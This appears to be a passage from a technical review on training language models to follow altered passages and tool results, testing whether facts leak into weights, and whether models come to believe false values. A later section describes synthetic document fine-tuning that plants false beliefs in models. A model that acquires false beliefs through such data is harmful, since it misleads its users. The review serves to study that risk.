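The T5 experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a target answer. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on pairs of responses to the same altered passage. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić. The model must name the head of state of Moore's country. The preferred response uses the passage to reach the answer Komšić, while the rejected response uses real-world facts to reach Charles III.

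Direct preference optimization, or DPO, compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the original, π₀. For an input x, which here contains the passage and the question, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the preferred response, whereas DPO also trains the model directly against its memorized answer.

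Bi and colleagues tested the models on ConFiQA, a benchmark they made by swapping entities in facts about popular Wikipedia subjects. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of responses that follow a passage with one altered fact. The last two give the same percentage for questions that require a chain of altered facts.

| Model | One fact, untrained | One fact, supervised | One fact, DPO | Chain, untrained | Chain, DPO |
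|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 | 38.8 | 52.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 | 21.7 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 | 14.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 | 10.0 | 54.9 |

DPO cut Qwen2-7B's memorization ratio on single facts from 65.4% to 13.5%. Scores changed little on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions that gives the model no passage to read, so the trained models apparently kept their own knowledge. This agrees with the DisentQA result.

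The supervised column is hard to reconcile with the earlier studies. Bi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning fails to teach the general habit of following the context, but it worked well for T5. It also worked better in a later comparison by Si and colleagues, raising a Llama3-8B model's ConFiQA score from 58.2% to 70.3%. Si and colleagues used different training questions, so the failure may be specific to one training set or choice of settings.

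Even before this training, Llama3-8B scored 35.8% in one of the two papers and 69.7% in the other on the single-fact part of ConFiQA. Bi and colleagues reject a response that mentions the original answer alongside the altered one, while Si and colleagues accept any response that contains the altered answer. The prompts may also have differed.

This scoring choice matters because models often mention both answers. On altered Natural Questions passages, untrained Llama3-8B gave the substitute in 60.7% of its responses and the original in 69.5%, so at least 30% contained both. Some of these responses were probably confused, but others may have told the user that the passage conflicted with what the model had learned, which can be the most helpful reply. After DPO, the model mentioned the original in only 8.5% of responses.

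Preference pairs carry a risk for private data. The rejected response contains the true value, so a developer who built pairs from customer records would train the model on values that should stay in the database. Training would make those values less likely in that context, but the weights could still encode which value to avoid. Pairs make more sense for public facts that the model already knows.

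### Reinforcement learning

Si and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, CANOE, trained models on synthetic questions about altered passages, ordinary passages, passages that required several steps of reasoning, and mixtures of up to three unrelated passages. It raised Llama3-8B's average accuracy on five short-answer tests from 51.9% to 73.1%.

They then replaced the altered passages with the same number of true ones and trained again. Average accuracy reached 67.8%, so three quarters of the gain on short answers did not depend on false statements. The altered passages mattered more for long answers. The source supported every statement in 66.6% of long responses before training, 69.7% after training without altered passages, and 74.6% after the full training.

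Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, trained models without altering any facts. They paired each question with two nearly identical passages, only one of which contained the information needed to answer it. When the passage contained that information, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored 0, and "I don't know" scored −1. When it didn't, "I don't know" scored 1 and any answer scored −1.

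They also tested 39 open models of up to 70 billion parameters, explicitly instructing them to use only the passage. The table shows some of the results on ConFiQA questions, as percentages of correct responses. In the last column, the passage did not contain the altered fact, and the correct response was to decline.

| Model | Original passage | Altered passage | Fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|
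| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.4 | 34.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.5 | 42.1 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, answering directly | 88.4 | 47.4 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning first | 89.6 | 54.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 29.6 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after paired training | 85.8 | 47.0 | 87.7 |

Qwen3.6, released in April 2026, had the best score of all 39 models on altered passages, but it still scored 35 points lower on them than on the originals. Newer open models still have this problem. Reasoning before answering helped Qwen3.6 follow altered passages but also made it far more likely to answer when the passage didn't contain the answer.

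Paired training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on altered passages from 29.6% to 47.0%, above that of the untrained 70-billion-parameter model. Its wrong answers fell from 52% to 34%, while the share of passages it declined to answer barely changed, from 18% to about 19%, so the gain did not come from declining less often. The two Qwen3 models that received the same training gained only 3.8 and 1.5 points.

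The pairing was important. Zhang and colleagues trained other models on answerable questions from one source and unanswerable questions from another. When the answerable questions all required a single passage and the unanswerable ones all required several, Llama-3.1-8B learned to tell the sources apart. It declined 95.6% of the multi-passage questions that it had enough information to answer, and it answered 83.2% of the single-passage questions that had no answer.

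The same shortcut could appear in agent training. If every altered result came from a customer database and every unhelpful result came from web search, a model could learn to follow database results and ignore web results regardless of their content. Developers should make both kinds of examples from the same tools and questions.

Reinforcement learning can also fail when a model gives a memorized value such a high probability that every response to a prompt repeats it. The responses then all earn the same reward, so GRPO, the method used in both of these studies, has nothing to reinforce. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) is named for this kind of limit. Supervised examples and preference pairs avoid it because the developer writes the response that agrees with the passage.

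In the same paper's experiments, models held on less firmly to rules they had seen often than to rarer ones, contrary to what research on in-weights learning suggests. According to the paper, earlier studies of knowledge conflicts did not control how strongly the model held its prior belief. We therefore can't assume that the most familiar facts need the most altered examples.

### From swapped names to real search results

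Si and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether these gains carry over. They trained Llama3-8B in three ways and tested each version on a range of tasks. FaithEval has multiple-choice questions with passages that contradict common knowledge. FollowRAG uses real search results, which are often noisy and may not contain the answer. The last two columns give the percentage of summaries and long answers in which a checking model found support for every statement.

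| Training | ConFiQA | FaithEval | FollowRAG | News summaries | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 64.2 | 58.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.3 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 55.3 |
| Context-DPO | 72.9 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| CANOE | 80.9 | 74.6 | 51.7 | 74.4 | 64.9 |

All three methods helped on ConFiQA, which swaps entities in the same way as the training data. But on FaithEval, which also uses false passages, supervised fine-tuning and DPO did worse than no training. These two methods seem to have taught the model to handle only one style of altered passage in one question format.

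Supervised fine-tuning also cut accuracy on real search results by more than half. The synthetic training passages always contained the answer, so the model may have learned to take an answer from the passage even when the correct one isn't there. But the CANOE model trained on the same questions and improved, so the training method must have played a part. Accuracy fell less for Qwen2.5-7B, from 45.3% to 41.7%.

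CANOE raised the scores in every column, but by much less on real search results than on swapped entities. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gained 40.1 points on ConFiQA and 3.4 on FollowRAG. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a model can't copy an answer from search results that don't contain it. A model can also answer many FollowRAG questions correctly from memory, which leaves less room to improve.

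Swapped entities are also an unusual kind of knowledge conflict. In practice, a conflict often arises because the world has changed since the model was trained. A passage about a company's new chief executive will mention when she took over and what she did before, and these details will fit together. Automatic swaps leave contradictions. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a training set of 99,094 altered examples, and one of its passages says the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois". In another printed example, the target answer is Sri Lanka, but the sentence shown from the passage still names the Maldives.

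As with nonsensical replacements, a model could learn to copy only when the text looks wrong. Aharoni and colleagues found a hint of this when their best single-answer model scored 84.98% on altered passages but 78.32% on the original ones. They suggest that the model may have detected that the altered text was unnatural. If so, it might not copy from a well-written passage about a real change.

The range of altered answers is also narrow. Ju and colleagues discarded 43% of their original questions, most often because the answer wasn't a named entity that their software could recognize. The remaining questions train a model to copy names, dates and numbers, but not descriptions or yes-or-no answers.

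In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, altered training improved results on unaltered NewsQA passages by 4.4 points, although the model had never trained on news. This is encouraging, but the test measures reading in general and doesn't isolate cases where the passage was right and the model's memory was out of date.

Natural conflicts also include passages that are wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) opens with two answers that repeat retrieved pages, one a joke in a forum thread and the other a satirical article. Both would count as successes under the memorization ratio.

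### Long answers and reasoning

Nearly all of this training rewards answers of a few words, but an agent usually has to explain what it found. When Si and colleagues rewarded Llama3-8B only for short answers, GPT-4o's rating of its long responses fell from 64.3 to 23.5 because the model copied spans from the passage. When they also rewarded long answers, the rating rose to 79.7. Training on short altered questions can therefore improve long answers, but only if it also scores the long answers.

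Another common task is to combine a tool result with general knowledge. If a database gives a supplier's new location as Lisbon, an agent arranging a call should use Lisbon time, which the database doesn't mention. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studied questions of this type, in which a model must accept a false premise and reason from it using facts it already knows. Fine-tuning on such questions quickly taught the model to repeat the entity named in the premise. In the supplier example, it would answer "Lisbon" when asked for the time zone. The paper concludes that fine-tuning does not easily teach a model to override one fact while still using others.

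The chains of altered facts in ConFiQA are somewhat useful for training agents, because the model has to carry one altered value into the next step, but each passage supplies every fact the chain needs. Training data for an agent should also include altered results whose consequences depend on ordinary knowledge. For example, if a result gives a different city, the model has to use what it knows about that city's time zone.

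Si and colleagues note that their training questions all involve a single exchange. In a long trajectory, a model may have to follow an altered value through several tool calls, with its own earlier reasoning also in the context. The counterfactual test in Search-Native Pretraining was somewhat closer to tool use, but those models had trained on real search results. A more informative test would train one agent on altered trajectories and another on the originals, then give both a live tool whose values have changed since pretraining. The tool could return a current list of office-holders, since the new values are true and the old ones are still in the weights.

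## How to test whether a fact was stored in the weights

Tests of context-faithfulness, such as the memorization ratio, measure what a model answers while a document or tool result is in its context, not what it could answer without one. Suppose a developer trains an agent on Kenny McRoy's trajectory, which gives his birth date as 19/05/1998, and then changes the date in the database to 20/06/2001. The agent looks him up and correctly reports the new date. If the developer disconnects the database and asks again, the agent may still answer 19/05/1998, which would show that the old date was stored in its weights.

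The small model that Kim and colleagues trained on invented biographies behaved this way. A poor score on context-faithfulness doesn't prove leakage either, because the model may be relying on something it learned in pretraining or may have misread the tool result. Storage therefore has to be tested separately. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between memory and tools, first asks each model a question without a tool, then shows it a tool result that may be wrong.

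### Removing the tool

The most direct measurement is a closed-book test before and after training. The test before training matters because strong models already know a great deal. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested models without search on BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long web searches. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of them, while open models built on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 averaged 1.5%. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp without search, with four attempts per question. On new questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days, every model tested scored below 2%. These figures are for finished models, so they don't show how much of the knowledge came from training on trajectories.

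Some researchers leave the tool on and look at cases where it fails. In *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025) counted correct answers after a failed retrieval as a sign of memorization. By this measure, fine-tuned models memorized more than retrieval-augmented ones. The fine-tuned models were also more accurate overall (72% against 52%).

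Removing the supporting documents but leaving search on can badly underestimate what an agent's weights hold. *LiveBrowseComp* tested models without search, then with search on but every document that supported the answer removed. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and the average over six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. The weights were the same in both tests, so the fruitless searches must have led the models away from answers they could give unaided. To measure what the weights store, the developer has to remove the search tool completely.

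A rise in closed-book accuracy can come from facts the model had already stored. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on an author's work made it reproduce 2.5 to 10.8 times as much of that author's test books word for word. The paper describes this as activating recall, which implies that the text was already in the weights. A developer can check for this by also testing facts that were left out of training. If recall of those facts rises too, the model has become readier to answer, and its higher accuracy on the trained facts is only weak evidence that training stored them.

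It is just as easy to conclude that a fact is missing from the weights when it is stored there. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice medical questions, and its accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%. In 77.3% of 300 newly failed cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer rather than forgetting. Showing the model four worked examples recovered 90% of the 300. An agent that has learned to search before every answer may fail a closed-book test for a similar reason, as the search models of Ponkshe and colleagues probably did.

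### Rewording and reversing the question

A model can also recall a fact when prompted with one wording but not another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a 410-million-parameter model the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model produced the right capital 99.5% of the time when given the start of that sentence, but never when given "- Capital of X:". Four times as much training didn't help.

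A second model received the same training on those capitals, but had first seen other facts in five wordings. It answered the list form correctly 97.7% of the time, although neither model had trained on that form. The final words before the answer mattered most. For the first model, accuracy was 2% when only the last word of the prompt matched the training sentence and 97% when the last four did.

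A test for leakage from trajectories should include both direct questions and the openings of sentences the agent was trained to write, along with several paraphrases. If the agent was trained to write "Kenny McRoy was born on 19/05/1998", it may fail to give the date when asked "What is Kenny's date of birth?" but give it when prompted with "Kenny McRoy was born on".

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) turned this distinction into two definitions. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and sampled eight responses to each question. A model has encoded a fact if most of its responses are correct on at least one of two tasks that supply the original text up to the answer. It knows the fact if most of its responses are correct on each of four ordinary questions, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall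 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first.

A test for leakage should use something like the first definition, because a private date has leaked if any wording of the question gets the model to reveal it. Trying more wordings also gives the model more chances to guess correctly, so the developer should ask it the same questions about people who never appeared in training. Calderon and colleagues excluded reasoning from their encoding tasks because a model might work out a fact from others it knows. A model can't work out an invented person's birth date from anything in pretraining, so the developer can let it reason in this case and detect more of what it has stored.

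Reversed questions, such as "Who was born on 19/05/1998?", are a hard test. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can name the club where Oasis played its first gig but can't say which band played its first gig at that club. The models in their study did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but not when the questions were multiple choice. A correct answer to a reversed question is therefore strong evidence that the model stored the fact, while a wrong answer is very weak evidence that it didn't.

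### Probabilities and multiple choice

Closed-book answers miss facts that training has made more likely but still too unlikely for the model to state. Suppose training raises the probability of Kenny's date from 1 in 16,800 to 1 in 1,000. The model will almost never state it, but the date's log-probability has risen by ln 16.8, or about 2.8 nats. Averaging the change in log-probability over hundreds of people would reveal a much smaller rise.

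Training may also make every date more probable, so the measurement should compare the true value with others of its type. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, does this with a fixed list of eight possible answers for each kind of fact. If p̃ is the true answer's share of the probability that the model gives to all eight, the score is

L = ln [p̃ / (1 − p̃)]

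A model with no preference has p̃ = 1/8 and scores −1.95, and a model that gives the true answer half the total probability scores 0.

The score still depends on the wording, and a raised probability doesn't mean that anyone could extract the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) measures the log-probability of one statement per fact and on that basis interprets forgetting as lost access, but acknowledges that it hasn't shown the forgotten facts to be recoverable. The text before the question may also matter. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) scores 50,000 passages both on their own and after an added document. For an agent, it would make sense to measure the date's probability after a bare question and again inside the usual trajectory format, with an empty tool result.

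Multiple-choice questions detect some facts that a model fails to state. In the trivia test of Chen, Wang and colleagues, multiple-choice accuracy barely changed while written answers got much worse. But the correct value is among the options, so the model may pick 19/05/1998 only because that string appeared in its training data. Using other people's birth dates from the training data as the wrong options removes this clue.

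The closest evidence that models store facts from text they wrote themselves comes mainly from multiple-choice tests. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models by reinforcement learning on factual questions, rewarding only the final answer. A model could write in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona and still answer correctly, so training reinforced the false statement along with the rest. Atmakuru and Goyal collected such statements and made each one an option in a four-choice question.

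After training on a response, the models chose its false statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 0.17 points for false statements the models made about questions outside the training set. The log-probabilities also jumped at the point of training, but only for the false statements in trained responses. The results were almost the same when the model had retracted the statement later in the same response.

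This makes leakage through restated values more plausible, because they are also text that a model writes and then trains on. The effect should be smaller for an agent that copies a date from a database, because these models had no tool result to copy from. Their false statements came from their own leanings, which training then strengthened.

### How fast the model relearns

A memory too weak to affect answers may still make the fact quicker to learn again. Zhou tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 576 invented facts. The model learned the correct answer for some facts, saw the subject and answer only separately for others, and learned a wrong answer for the rest. Zhou then trained the model on about 3,000 new facts, so that it partly forgot the old ones, and taught it each original fact again.

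Facts the model had once learned improved faster, by an average of 0.177 nats more over the early updates. By a rougher estimate, restoring them took about 18% fewer updates than teaching facts the model had never seen. Having learned a wrong answer gave no such advantage, so the benefit came from the specific pairing rather than familiarity with the subject. The effect is real but small, given that the model had once answered at least 90% of these facts correctly. The learned facts also still had a higher probability when relearning began, so the probability score would have detected them without the relearning test. Zhou found that the advantage remained after adjusting for this difference in starting probability.

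Slow relearning doesn't prove that a fact is absent from the weights. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on a version with some rules deleted. For one level of the grammar, relearning the deleted rules took longer than learning them from random weights, because training first had to undo the suppression caused by fine-tuning. A model trained on random birth dates for Kenny might relearn his true date slowly for a similar reason, since it has learned to spread its guesses across many dates.

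Real facts also complicate the test because the model may already partly know them from pretraining. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that traces of knowledge from before fine-tuning were the strongest predictor of which biomedical codes a model went on to learn. A partly known fact could therefore look as if the model had memorized it from a training trajectory.

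### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

When a model recites a real fact, the developer needs to know which stage of training stored it. To investigate this, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering model that reads up to 100 retrieved passages at once. They replaced the correct answer with a different one in every passage that contained it. They then compared questions whose answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data with questions whose answers had not, a split that Longpre and colleagues had also used. The table gives the memorization ratio as a percentage.

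| Test questions | Answer not seen in fine-tuning | Answer seen in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.45 | 4.14 |
| TriviaQA | 2.75 | 9.37 |
| Natural Questions, replaced with an answer to another reading of the question | 1.59 | 10.16 |

If the remembered answers came from pretraining, the ratios in the two columns should be similar. The ratio is three to nine times as high for seen answers, so Chen, Zhang and Choi infer that the remembered answers came almost entirely from fine-tuning.

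Splitting test questions by whether their answers occurred in fine-tuning supports reasonable inferences about the answers the model gave, but not about what the weights held. An answer such as "1995" may have occurred in fine-tuning with a different question, so the split doesn't show whether the model had seen the fact itself. Answers that never occurred in fine-tuning are also likely to be rarer names, which the model would know less well from pretraining.

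Another result in the same paper points to memory from pretraining. When a random half of the relevant passages were altered, a model with no memory of the answer should have given the original and the substitute about equally often. For answers not seen in fine-tuning, the original made up 62% of these two kinds of response on Natural Questions and 75% on TriviaQA. Some of this may be because the substitutes read awkwardly. Still, the model could easily have had knowledge from pretraining in its weights and not used it when all 100 passages contradicted it.

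A cleaner comparison classifies each fact by whether the model knew it before fine-tuning and whether the fine-tuning data contained it. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tests prior knowledge by asking each question several times, with a different set of worked examples each time, and keeps only the facts that the model always or never gets right. After training, accuracy on the facts the model never got right measures what training added. *NanoKnow* (2026) instead separates questions by whether their answers appear in the text the model was pretrained on.

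### A test with invented facts

Researchers have run closed-book tests on LMLMs with the database turned off and on question-answering models trained on altered passages. No published study appears to have randomized the tool results in agent trajectories and then measured what the weights retained, though the experiment would not be expensive.

The developer starts with a pretrained model that can already use tools and invents 400 people, each with a birth date drawn uniformly from 16,800 possible dates. Since nobody wrote about these people before the test, anything the model says about them afterwards is either a guess or something it learned in training. In each trajectory, the agent looks up a person, repeats the birth date, works out an age and answers a question.

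First, the developer trains the model to answer closed-book questions about a separate group of invented people. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that this would help the model recall facts it learns later when it has no tool. The group also serves as a check, because if the model can't recall it at the end, the test can't detect storage. The developer then makes five copies of the model and trains each on the same 400 people for the same number of steps.

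| Copy | Date in the tool result | Trained to predict the tool result? | Trained to predict the restated date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | True | Yes | Yes |
| Results masked | True | No | Yes |
| Restated values masked too | True | No | No |
| Fixed false value | One false date per person | No | Yes |
| Random values | New date on every pass | No | Yes |

The second copy follows what *ACC* (2026) describes as the standard way to fine-tune agents. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a method for training agents to query databases, uses the same mask partly to keep the model from memorizing the rows it retrieves. Comparing the second copy with the third shows how much leaks through the restated dates.

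The fixed-false copy should store its date about as readily as the results-masked copy stores the true one, since both dates are invented.

If the random-values copy gives the true date more often than chance, the software has left a clue unaltered, such as an age calculated from the true date. The trajectories should contain the rewordings and calculations found in real ones, and the developer should alter them with the same software intended for real data. If the trajectories followed a tidy template, the random-values copy would pass automatically, even if the software would miss such clues in real data.

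After training, the developer removes the tool and asks each copy about all 400 people in several wordings, recording the probability scores and the multiple-choice answers. The developer also asks about another 400 invented people who were in no training data, to measure how often guessing succeeds. Finally, the developer reconnects the tool, now containing new people and dates, and tests how accurately each copy reads its results.

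### Which results would favour randomization

If recall is near 10%, the standard error with 400 facts is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or about 1.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two copies at that level is about 2.1 points, so a gap of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. Comparing the copies person by person should reduce that error somewhat.

Training runs also vary, which the standard error doesn't account for. Zhou set a margin in advance for calling two training histories equivalent, but models with the same history and different random seeds differed by more than that margin. Each copy should therefore be trained several times.

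The percentages in the next table are made up to illustrate four possible outcomes. They give closed-book recall of the true date.

| Unmasked | Results masked | Restated values masked too | Random values | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 6% | 0% | Randomize |
| 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% | Choose the copy that reads the tool better |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Mask the tool results only |
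| 30% | 10% | 6% | 6% | Find what the software missed |

The results in the first row would support randomization over masking. They would mean that masking the restated dates reduced leakage, but the model still learned some dates from rewordings or calculated ages that the mask missed. The random copy would also have to read the live tool's results at least as well as the other copies, since a model that misreads the database isn't useful, even if it stores no dates.

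In the second row, both methods keep the dates out of the weights, so the choice depends on how accurately each copy of the model reports new dates. If the fully masked copy reports 85% correctly and the random copy 97%, randomization is still the better method. If they are equally accurate, masking is preferable because it leaves the training data true.

The result in the third row would be evidence against randomization as a remedy for leakage. I think this result is quite possible when the model already copies well and a short fine-tuning run uses each trajectory only once or twice. The developer should repeat the test with as many passes over the data as the real training will use.

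If a copy recalls none of the 400 dates, its true rate of recall could still be as high as about 0.75%. In a database of a million customers, that would be 7,500 people. A developer with private records should therefore test many more than 400 facts and give more weight to the probability scores.

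## Whether models come to believe the altered values

In the altered grant trajectory, the agent writes that a town of 48,213 people has 31,870 residents. Training on such statements could teach the model the false number, damage its true knowledge about similar places, or make it less truthful in general. Researchers have studied all three harms, but mostly with training text that contains no source for the model to copy the false statement from. Altered tool results do provide a source, so they are probably less harmful than much of that evidence suggests.

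### Learning the false value

Li and colleagues found little sign that models learn the false values. When asked without a passage, their models gave the false training answers at most 1.1 percentage points more often after KAFT than before. But the researchers counted only the answers the models gave, so they could have missed false values that had become much more likely without becoming the top answer.

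Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show how large such a hidden change can be. They trained models on repeated false statements, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, and matched models on the true versions. After 500 false statements per fact, a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but in those cases its lead in log-probability had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15.

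They also used the models in a guessing game, in which a program picks one of eight cities based on a model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities. False training changed the choice from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards. On 26 of those boards, the model still preferred the true capital when tested directly.

With 1,000 statements per fact, eight models of up to 48 billion parameters preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. In the game, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matched models. Enough repetition will therefore change a model's direct answer, but the model may not use the false fact consistently.

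Training on varied text can make a model believe a false claim more deeply. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning. One language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted, and another model trains on them. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues count a claim as deeply believed if the model uses it in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true claims. Most claims that didn't contradict basic world knowledge passed these tests after training on 40,000 documents. Telling the model that it had just trained on something false lowered its belief only slightly.

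Models usually came to believe a false claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Among models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones believed the false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, so we can't count on newer models knowing too much to accept a false value. Paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much less well when the model had to reason from the claim. Trajectories that all share one format may therefore produce a shallow belief that still shows up in a closed-book test.

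These models had no source in their context. The closest experiment to altered tool results is in Sutradhar and Roger (2026), *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They put a fact in a tag at the start of the prompt, masked it from the loss, and trained the model on a document that treated the fact as true. They did this for 1,025 facts, most of them false, with about 500 documents per fact. They wanted a model that would believe whatever the tag contained, which is useful for safety tests, but would behave normally without the tag.

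This worked with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only at the lowest of three learning rates. Training at that rate did not increase the model's belief in the false facts when the tag was absent, but training at twice and four times that rate did. All three rates worked equally well when the tag was present, so a developer who tested only with the tag would not have noticed the problem.

The chats in the training data also mattered. They made up about 5.6% of the examples and included ordinary questions, answered by the original model, with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on documents alone, the rate of belief without the tag was 56% at the lowest learning rate and 77% at the highest. Some of this apparent belief may have come from a general tendency to agree with false claims rather than from memory of particular ones.

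Their documents also gave the model more to memorize than a restated tool result would. In one example, the tag includes the claim that Jupiter's Great Red Spot disappeared in December 2026, and the document adds the exact day and the spacecraft's orbit number, which the model can't copy from the tag. An altered trajectory has the same weakness if a language model rewrites the reasoning and adds plausible details that the tool never returned.

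The effect that Li and colleagues measured could therefore also be small for current models and hundreds of repetitions, but developers can't safely assume this. The size of the effect depends on the learning rate and the rest of the training data.

### Damage to true knowledge

Fine-tuning on false premises can degrade stored knowledge, according to *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*. Its main evidence comes from small transformers trained on an invented network of facts until they could combine two facts to infer a third. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions with a false premise. In a third of the questions, the premise changed the first of the two facts, and in another third it changed the second. In the rest it was irrelevant, as in asking where the Eiffel Tower would be if New York were in Canada.

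The models never did well on questions with an irrelevant premise, even though these made up a third of their training questions. They may have forgotten the original facts, or they may have learned to repeat the place named in the premise. A model using this shortcut could answer "Canada" even if it still had the Eiffel Tower's location in its weights.

A control experiment makes simple forgetting less likely. The researchers fine-tuned the same kind of model to write out the two stored facts before answering, with no false premise, and it reached 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning alone didn't erase the facts. The study doesn't report a closed-book test of the original facts after training on false premises, so it doesn't show whether that training erased them.

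Larger models gave mixed results. Fine-tuning on 160 examples helped GPT-4o ignore irrelevant premises but made Llama 3.1 8B worse at it. When the researchers mixed false premises into the small models' training from the start, accuracy approached 100% on every kind of question. This suggests that it is better to mix altered examples with ordinary ones throughout training than to save them for a final stage.

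There is stronger evidence that learning new facts damages old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S model on different mixtures of facts it already knew and facts it didn't, then tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and its test accuracy fell as it did so. A simple linear formula described the pattern well:

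accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of known facts the model has fitted, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same fraction for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has fitted only the known half, and 36.4% when it has fitted everything. Accuracy also fell on kinds of facts that weren't in the training data, but by less.

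Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. After 50 passes over the data, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had originally known best. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training after 5 to 10 passes, it still answered 95.6% of them correctly. Removing the unknown facts from the training data also prevented most of the damage.

The original experiments used only one model, but later work reproduced the result in others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a Qwen 2.5 model lost about 15 points on well-known facts as it learned new ones, but almost nothing when its training data contained only known facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites similar findings for long answers and for instruction data.

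The damage depends on how closely the new names resemble real ones. The Qwen experiments used invented places such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. After a model learned 10,000 such places and their countries, its accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points. When random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" replaced the names, accuracy fell by 2.1 points. With a million facts, it fell by 39 points for the realistic names and at most 4 for the identifiers.

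The paper explains this with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has a vector k and each answer has a vector u. If the model trains on a new subject j with answer a, its score for answer y to a question about an old subject h changes by

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate, the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way, and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is large for Bergadena and Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan toward Greece as well.

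The formula also suggests that altered tool results should do less damage. When a model copies answer a from a tool result, its probability for a is already near 1, so ū is almost equal to u_a and the change is close to zero. This is an inference, because the derivation concerns closed-book questions, but it agrees with the earlier argument that training on copied values changes the weights little.

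A trajectory that restates a value after its source has disappeared lacks this protection. Gekhman and colleagues cite a finding by Lin and colleagues (2024) that training a model on text written with the help of retrieved documents made the model less factual, and suggest that the new facts in that text were the cause.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work by Sun and colleagues in which answers learned in fine-tuning also became more likely in unrelated contexts. If a developer uses the same few replacement names throughout a data set, the model might therefore give those names in answer to other questions.

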